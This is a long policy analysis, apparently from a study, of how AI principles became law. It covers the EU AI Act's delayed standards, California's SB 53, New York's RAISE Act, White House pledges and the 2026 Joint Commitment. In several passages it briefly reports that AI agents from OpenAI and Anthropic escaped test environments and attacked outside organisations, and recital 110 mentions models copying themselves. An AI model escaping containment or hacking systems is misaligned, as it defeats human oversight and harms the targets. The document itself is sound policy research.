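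The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform many tasks and serve as components in other companies' products. All providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

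The guidelines were little help with any of this. The AI HLEG wrote in its 2018 draft that all current AI was "still domain-specific", and the group built its method on that assumption. Companies were supposed to adapt the list of questions to each system's use, because recommending songs raises different problems from recommending medical treatment. But the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know most of its future uses. Only the draft's section on long-term risks dealt with more general systems, and the group cut that section down to a footnote.

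The Commission's 2021 proposal had the same weakness, since it classified systems as high-risk based on their intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The Council added rules on general-purpose systems to its version in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared that November. The Parliament then wrote duties for what it called foundation models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules and argued for codes of conduct instead. The final compromise imposes binding duties and lets companies use a code of practice to show that they comply.

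Some subjects overlap with the guidelines, such as documentation and robustness, but the description of the risks is much closer to two other documents. Recital 110 refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same words appear in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the UK's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023. The recital also mentions models "making copies of themselves", a phrase from the G7's code of conduct, published two days before the declaration. EU negotiators reached their deal on the Act less than six weeks after the declaration. The recital helps explain what counts as a systemic risk, and the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce such risks.

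## What happened to the EU rules after they became law?

Most of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The first of them were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a new EU law postponing them by 16 months came into force six days before that date. The main official reason was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The rules on general-purpose models started on time, and the Commission can now enforce them.

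### Why the duties need technical standards

Article 15 of the Act requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Neither article specifies how accurate a tool for screening job applicants must be, or how to test whether the person overseeing it would notice a mistake. Harmonised standards are meant to turn these requirements into procedures that engineers can follow and auditors can check.

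Following a standard is optional. But once the Commission has assessed a standard and cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, authorities must presume that a system meeting the standard meets the duties that the standard covers. A company that uses another method has to show that the method is good enough. Without standards, providers of some biometric systems cannot assess their own products and have to pay an independent assessor.

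CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, write the standards. They set up a joint AI committee in June 2021, and organisations from more than 20 countries take part, including businesses, researchers, consumer groups and NGOs. Seven European Commission officials had registered as observers when the Commission described the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They review drafts and advise on the law, but they have no vote and don't write the text.

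The Ombudsman was acting on a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which argued that a few large companies dominate the work. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, but the Commission had told it that it held no documents showing them, which makes the complaint hard for outsiders to check. The affiliations matter because a standard on bias has to set how much checking is enough, which legislators left open. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) still called for more openness from the standards bodies.

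The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. Accounts of the second deadline differ. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives August 2025, while the committee's slides, in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give August 2026. CEN and CENELEC had published none of the standards by August 2025 and one by August 2026. In its slides, the committee attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the time it takes to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard.

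To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let some standards skip the final formal vote. If national members approve a draft during the earlier consultation, any remaining comments are held for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for quality management, which Article 17 of the Act requires. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision citing it applied.

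The other standards were still in development that month. In June, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* listed a projected publication date of January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard, and its *prEN 18229-1* listed May 2027 for the standard on keeping logs. A company preparing for the original deadline therefore had no cited standard for its duties on data, human oversight or accuracy.

### What the 2026 regulation changed

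According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, after companies and member states had complained about the missing standards. It wanted the duties to start once standards and other guidance were available, or by final dates at the latest. The European Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates and adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026.

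| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

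The regulation also changed some duties. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, but now have to take measures to support their learning. AI in machinery no longer falls under the Act's main rules, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. The regulation also narrowed the definition of "safety component", so some AI features in products, such as those that only add convenience, are no longer classed as high-risk unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

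### Was the delay justified?

The regulation's preamble gives practical reasons for the delay. Standards were late, many national authorities were not in place, and companies faced a compliance burden "heavier than expected". Starting on time would have forced companies to guess what the duties meant and perhaps redo the work when the standards arrived. Governments might also have interpreted the same duty differently. According to the preamble, the delay does not reduce the level of protection the Act seeks to achieve.

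Digital-rights groups opposed the proposal as a rollback of protections, and the rules on older systems give them a good argument. The high-risk duties cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A company that sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same model after that date without meeting them. The postponement gives companies 16 more months to put systems on the market under this exemption. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

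The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the regulation from the opposite side. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only gained time. She has a point about the core duties, because the articles on risk management, human oversight and accuracy are the same as before. A company that found them excessive in 2026 will probably still think so in 2027.

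The case for some delay is strong, because companies could not solve the problem of missing standards themselves. The case for the rules on older systems is weaker, because lawmakers could have postponed the duties and still required systems sold during the extra months to comply by a later date, as they did for public authorities.

### A voluntary code for general-purpose models

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The Commission relies instead on a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the AI Office with comments from about a thousand participants. The Code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of the most powerful models, who are asked to write a safety framework.

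The duties behind the Code bind every provider, whether or not it signs. Signing gives a provider an accepted way to show compliance and possibly a lower fine, much as signing the code on labelling AI-generated content does. Signing has a weaker effect than following a harmonised standard. The Code gives no presumption of conformity, so a signatory could in principle follow every measure and still have to defend itself.

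OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the Code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta therefore has to show by other means that it meets all of its duties, and xAI has to do so for transparency and copyright. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

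The original Act allowed the Commission to formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. The 2026 regulation removed that power, which also removed one way for the Code to gain more legal force. The stated reason was that codes have too little legal effect to need such approval.

### The first enforcement cases

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

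OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to face questions. Over the summer, both disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments. OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information, which *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called the first test of the rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

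By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened a formal investigation and was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin that month or in January.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies were testing when their agents escaped. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had already disputed the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission might also point out that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. The companies could reply that they never meant to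 test anything outside the laboratory. If the exemption applies, some of the most dangerous failures could happen at a stage that the Act doesn't regulate.

Verification is another weakness. The most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, as three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example on the computing power a company used. They also want the Commission to go beyond requesting information where necessary, up to fines and removal from the market.

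The 2026 regulation gave the AI Office separate powers over certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a company under investigation offers to change its behaviour, the AI Office can make the promise binding on that company without a new law, and can fine the company for breaking it.

### Did the ban on abusive images move faster?

Prediction 3 is that clear norms against bodily harm spread furthest. The 2026 regulation allows a comparison between types of norms because it both delayed the duties on fairness and oversight and banned two kinds of AI system.

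The expert group called for fairness and human oversight in its April 2019 guidelines. The corresponding duties will first apply in December 2027, more than eight and a half years later. The Commission's November 2025 proposal contained no ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people. Around the end of that year, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of women and some of children, which caused an international outcry. A ban on such systems became law in July 2026 and has applied since 2 December, less than a year after the scandal.

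The United States moved about as quickly. Senators introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and it became law in May 2025 after passing the House by 409 votes to 2. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress passed no comparable law on fairness or human oversight in AI. The American law punishes publication, while the European ban also restricts the companies that supply the tools.

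Part of the difference in speed was procedural. Lawmakers added the European ban to a bill they had to finish before August 2026, whereas the fairness duties needed an entirely new law. The ban also extended an existing norm. EU law already required member states to punish offences involving child sexual abuse material, and a 2024 directive covered manipulated intimate images, so legislators didn't have to persuade anyone that the conduct was wrong.

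The regulation's preamble links sexual images to bodily harm, though they are not bodily harm in the ordinary sense, by stating that non-consensual intimate material "constitutes sexual violence and abuse". Campaigners against female genital mutilation similarly presented it as violence against women. The ban is easy to apply to a "nudification" app, which exists to undress people in photographs. A general image generator breaks the ban only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which leaves much for courts to decide.

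Public scandal is a plausible rival explanation, though it probably helps most when legislators can respond with a short prohibition. The American law also followed widely reported cases, including those of schoolgirls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. Scandals about unfair algorithms have not had the same effect. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, and had used a risk model that treated nationality as a factor. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the Commission proposed the AI Act three months later, but the Act's duties on systems that assess people's eligibility for benefits still don't apply.

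Whether a rule takes effect on time may depend more on its clarity than on whether it prevents bodily harm. The Act's original bans, on practices such as social scoring and the mass scraping of facial images, applied from February 2025, before its other main duties. Most of these bans do not concern physical injury. A company can obey them by avoiding the banned practices, so they could start without technical standards. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system also took effect on time, although it is procedural.

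The evidence only partly supports prediction 3. Clear prohibitions became enforceable faster than general duties, but two jurisdictions are too few to show that prohibitions also spread further. It is also unclear whether bodily harm is the reason they became enforceable faster.

### Did the Act's norms fail, or only its timetable?

Prediction 4 is that governments stop disputing a norm once it is settled. All 27 EU governments backed the Act in February 2024, so its norms count as settled among them by this test's definition. Twenty-one months later, the Commission proposed postponing the central duties, and the Council and the Parliament agreed. That counts against the prediction if the prediction is read literally.

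The failure of the timetable explains much of this. The standards were late, and lawmakers left the duties on oversight and accuracy unchanged. They also made it easier to check for bias, which suggests they had not turned against fairness as a norm. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias under strict conditions, and the regulation extended this permission to other providers and to organisations that use AI.

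But the late standards don't explain why the duty to train staff became weaker or why machinery needed separate treatment. Companies' objections also went beyond the late standards. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause and argued that complex rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. The Commission ruled out a pause that month, then proposed one in November. Governments were still weighing fairness against its cost, even if nobody argued that AI should be unfair. They didn't weigh the ban on child sexual abuse material against its cost.

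These norms had not reached internalisation. The high-risk duties had never applied, so the law had given companies little chance to make a habit of following them. The postponement is therefore weak evidence against norm theory, though it is still evidence that norms can be disputed after every government has formally accepted them.

If most of the standards are ready in 2027 and governments still postpone the duties beyond the new dates, the timetable will no longer be a good explanation for the delay. It will also help to see how companies behave in the meantime, especially whether they check recruitment tools for bias before any authority can make them.

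## Why did company safety pledges become state law but not federal law in the United States?

The United States has no federal law on the safety of the most capable AI models, even though American companies train most of them. Those companies have made several rounds of safety pledges since 2023, some at the White House. California, New York and Illinois have turned parts of the pledges into binding rules. The federal government made one part compulsory in 2023, dropped that requirement in January 2025, and returned to voluntary agreements in 2026.

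### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House. These included promises to have people inside and outside the company try to make a model misbehave before release (a practice called red-teaming), to protect the trained model from theft, and to report publicly on what it can and can't do. Eight more companies joined that September. The version they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), includes a promise to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. In both versions, the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering much the same issues took effect.

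Companies made more precise pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

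Companies had promised to publish frameworks by February 2025, and they kept that promise unevenly. Outsiders could check whether a company had published one on time but not much else, because each company chose its own thresholds and decided for itself whether it had crossed them.

### California's first attempt

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It also required them to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general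 could sue developers that broke these rules.

Wiener argued that the bill only required large AI companies to keep their promise to test their models for catastrophic risks. The companies had promised the testing, but none had promised to accept legal liability for carelessness or to let a state official sue them. OpenAI opposed the bill and said the federal government should set the rules. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

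The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Wiener replied that the companies' voluntary commitments were unenforceable and that such commitments rarely worked out well for the public.

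Newsom's objection to SB 1047's size threshold probably wasn't decisive, because a year later he signed a law that also applies only to the largest models. The two differ mainly in what they require of developers.

### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead a study. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose their safety practices, outsiders help assess the risks, employees can safely report problems, and the government collects incident reports. The report draws partly on the history of tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about the health risks.

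Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow this advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside assessors, and protect unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

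California requires companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it leaves them to decide which risks are acceptable, as the EU's AI Act largely does. If a company departs from its published framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty. The law turns each company's promise into a duty but lets the company choose most of the content. A company can weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Companies may not make false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

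SB 53 omits the most demanding parts of SB 1047, including the duty of reasonable care and the shutdown requirement. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own law. As passed, the bill prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with California's, dropped the prohibition, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and assigned oversight to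 a new office in its financial regulator. Hochul said the law built on California's framework and created a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states.

| | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that signed | Companies above 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties also require revenue above $500 million | Main duties apply above the same two thresholds |
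| Safety framework | Publish one | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Incident reports | No deadline or reporting procedure | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Explain whether outsiders help to assess risks | Explain any use of outside assessors | No mandatory audit |
| Stopping a model | Promise not to develop or deploy it if safeguards are inadequate | Only if the company's own framework requires it | Only if the company's own framework requires it |
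| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Frameworks due in February 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois's law, SB 315, resembles the other two and also takes effect at the start of 2027, but it goes further. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audit requirement restores one of the main duties that California lost after the veto of SB 1047.

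New York's amendments are a clear case of what policy transfer research calls copying, and they support prediction 5, that borrowing leaves traces in the text. The copying made the law weaker than the bill New York's legislature had passed, so a rule can lose strength when another government adopts it.

### Did legislators codify the pledges?

For SB 53, the evidence on the citation part of the attribution test is unusually good. In the bill's findings, legislators wrote that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient to protect the public. Anthropic endorsed the bill on similar grounds, saying it would formalise what the company and several competitors already did.

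But the findings refer to what companies were doing, and the Seoul commitments may not have been the reason they were doing it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar document, its Preparedness Framework, that December. Both documents, and SB 1047 as Wiener introduced it, came months before the Seoul commitments. The commitments probably helped by spreading the practice to companies that had no framework. By 2025 a legislator could describe frameworks as normal, which would have been difficult when only two or three companies had one.

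Legislators also enacted only some of the promises. The promise to publish a framework became law in all three states. The Seoul promise not to build or release a model with inadequate safeguards is legally binding on a company only if the company has written it into its own framework. One reason may be that the state would have to decide when safeguards are inadequate, whereas anyone can see whether a company has published a document.

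### A federal duty that lasted less than fifteen months

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 turned one of the White House pledges into a legal duty. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) states that the order "built on the voluntary commitments" of 15 companies.

Biden's executive order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of their red-team tests. The threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological data. The companies had already promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments, but the order made this mandatory. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence.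 Critics doubted that the act covered routine safety reports from software companies, though no court ruled on the question.

The department began collecting reports in early 2024 and proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports that September, but it never completed the rule. The Republican platform for the 2024 election had promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden had issued the order without Congress, so Trump could revoke it without Congress's consent.

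The order is no longer in force, but its computing threshold still helps determine which companies state law covers. It covered any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", and SB 53 uses the same phrase to define a frontier model. The phrase is long and technical enough to be good evidence of copying. The shared number is further evidence, since the EU chose a different threshold, 10^25, for its strictest model rules.

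### Rules for the government's own AI

Another federal route began before the company pledges, when the White House published the non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. Its five principles are that people should have safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative where appropriate. Biden's order required the government's budget office to set minimum safeguards for federal agencies and listed the Blueprint as one source for them.

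In a March 2024 memo, the federal budget office required agencies to test AI that affected people's rights or safety, check it for discrimination and tell people when it contributed to a decision against them. Agencies that could not meet these requirements generally had to stop using the system. A second memo that autumn covered purchasing and passed some of the requirements on to suppliers through their contracts.

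The Trump administration replaced both memos in April 2025. Its versions dropped the separate duty to look for discrimination, but for "high-impact" uses they still require testing, impact assessments, human oversight and a way to appeal. Some of the Blueprint's content therefore survived the change of president, which ended the reporting duty on companies. The safeguards may have been easier to keep because they limited what officials could do with AI without restricting what private developers could build. They depend on the same kind of authority as Biden's order, so a later administration can rewrite them just as quickly.

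### Voluntary testing and export controls in 2026

The Trump administration at first rejected most federal oversight of AI models, but moved back towards it in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let a government institute test their models before release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change from an approach that favoured rapid innovation without guardrails.

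In early June Trump signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls let the government restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals, which makes them a powerful tool against a company with customers worldwide. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

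Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that all this amounts to licensing in practice. The best reason to agree is that companies have seen the government take a competitor's models off the market, which makes its offer to review a model for 30 days hard to refuse. But the order did not require companies to ask permission before releasing a model. One use of export controls and one request to a company are also thin evidence of a whole system.

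Even if the argument is right, this licensing lacks the published conditions that usually come with a licence requirement. The administration reviewed its framework with major developers at the White House on 4 August and decided to share the details only with companies that might take part, according to Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Smaller developers complained, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). They had good reason, because a company outside the group can't prepare for the tests without knowing what they contain. State legislators can't copy the framework either.

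This arrangement is odd by Abbott and colleagues' three dimensions. Officials have a great deal of practical authority over the companies, as they would under a strong law, but the companies have little formal obligation, and nobody outside the group can tell how precise the requirements are.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The most prominent federal pledge came after a summer in which AI agents from several companies broke out of test environments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments,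 did not sign.

Trump published the document on his social network, Truth Social. It has one page of text and one of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces the wording of its four "layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
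- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. According to the text, quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time, but the companies will carry them out whether or not a law requires it.

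Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and includes no penalty for a company that ignores it. A regulator might still act against a signatory for deceiving the public, especially since the text says the controls will give customers confidence in the technology. That seems unlikely at present, because Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with misuse but, as Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can punish deceptive promises.

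The signatories of the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI disagreed with some of the president's advisers about what it meant. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it in many ways a positive step that left questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed, and told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

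The Joint Commitment originally had no dates, but a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has since added some. Trump created this "Super Intelligence Force" in early October, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It adopted its charter later that month, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

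On 3 December the White House published the deadlines that the task force and the companies had agreed on, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, and the promises are still voluntary.

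On paper, the federal pledge is stricter than some state laws. California and New York don't require an outside audit, and Illinois won't until 2028. But an auditor hired under the Joint Commitment reports to the company's board, and the published terms don't require the company to share the results with the government or the public.

The Joint Commitment shows some but not all of Floridi's four signs that soft law will lead to binding rules. It names who is responsible, and the companies will review their standards as models improve. However, it mentions legislation without giving a timetable, and the reporting stays inside each company. The 2023 commitments were clearer about future regulation, which their signatories expected to replace them.

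### Why the states and Washington diverged

One common explanation is that presidents can easily reverse each other's orders. This explains why the reporting duty ended in January 2025, but not why Congress never put the duty into a statute, either before Trump revoked it or afterwards. California's governor couldn't abolish SB 53 in the same way, because repealing a statute would take another vote of the legislature.

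One reason the pledges have not become federal law is deadlock in Congress, which Duball describes as at an impasse in September 2026. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said then that consensus was elusive and that technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's own AI task force. Congress can legislate on AI, since it passed the Take It Down Act on intimate images almost unanimously. But a law on frontier models is harder to pass because it raises the question of whether federal law should override state laws on the same subject, which is known as pre-emption. Many Republicans and technology companies want pre-emption, while many Democrats will not accept it without strong federal rules.

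Supporters of pre-emption first tried to get it without such rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, because some supporters of the ban voted to remove it after a compromise fell apart, but it was still a heavy defeat. An attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill also failed later that year.

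In December 2025, Trump then tried to discourage state laws by executive order. A president can't override a state statute alone, so he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also threatened some states' federal broadband funding and asked officials to draft a pre-emption bill for Congress. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois adopted SB 315 the following July. The pressure may have worked better on the president's own party. In February 2026, the White House told Republican legislators in Utah that it opposed an AI transparency bill, and the bill did not pass.

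The contrast with Utah suggests that party control matters. Democrats held the governorship and both houses of the legislature in California, New York and Illinois, so nobody had to trade safety rules for pre-emption. But party control isn't enough, because a Democratic governor vetoed California's SB 1047. The state got its law only after Wiener removed most of the requirements that companies had not already agreed to.

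The companies' wish for a single rule is the least straightforward explanation. Developers would rather follow one national law than fifty state laws, so they have a reason to support federal legislation. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed such a law in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which treats the White House commitments as one of the existing building blocks. If companies alone had decided the matter, this preference should have produced a federal law, unless they preferred no law at all.

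The same preference made state laws easier to accept, provided that the states copied each other. A large developer normally publishes one safety framework on its website, and it would gain little from following that framework in California and ignoring it in Texas. Bradford considers this preference for one practice everywhere necessary for the Brussels effect, and it lets California's law influence how companies behave in states with no such law. Hochul's amendments kept the added burden of a second state law low. SB 53 also allows California's emergency services office to accept reports made under a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's.

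Pre-emption therefore seems to be the main obstacle in Congress. Without a federal statute, no binding federal rules survived, because executive orders are easy to revoke. The states could act because they had governing majorities and a text that developers could accept.

A weak federal law that overrode the states' laws would also remove the only binding rules in American law that came from these pledges. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, which the New York State Assembly published in September 2026, the lead sponsors of the three state laws called recent cases of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot".

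Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted a bill called the Great American AI Act. It appeared in the same week as Trump's June order and OpenAI's proposal (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), but it has not become law. Obernolte has long argued for a single national standard. To get one through the Senate, its supporters would probably have to offer duties at least as strong as California's. Trump also still opposed federal AI legislation when he signed the Joint Commitment.

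## Have AI principles led to treaties?

Wallach and colleagues point out that states can use voluntary principles to test commitments before making them formal. For AI, this has so far produced one treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which is not yet in force. The G7's code of conduct for AI developers is still voluntary, although some companies now report on how they follow it. States agreed on principles for autonomous weapons in 2019 but have not started negotiating a treaty.

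| | Framework Convention on AI | G7 Hiroshima code | Autonomous-weapons talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who negotiated | 46 Council of Europe members, the EU and 11 other states | The G7 governments and the EU | Parties to a 1980 convention on conventional weapons |
| What they promised | Measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Nothing themselves; the code asks developers to assess and reduce risks | To follow eleven guiding principles and keep drafting |
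| What binds | The convention, once in force, on those that ratify it | Nothing | Only the existing law of war |
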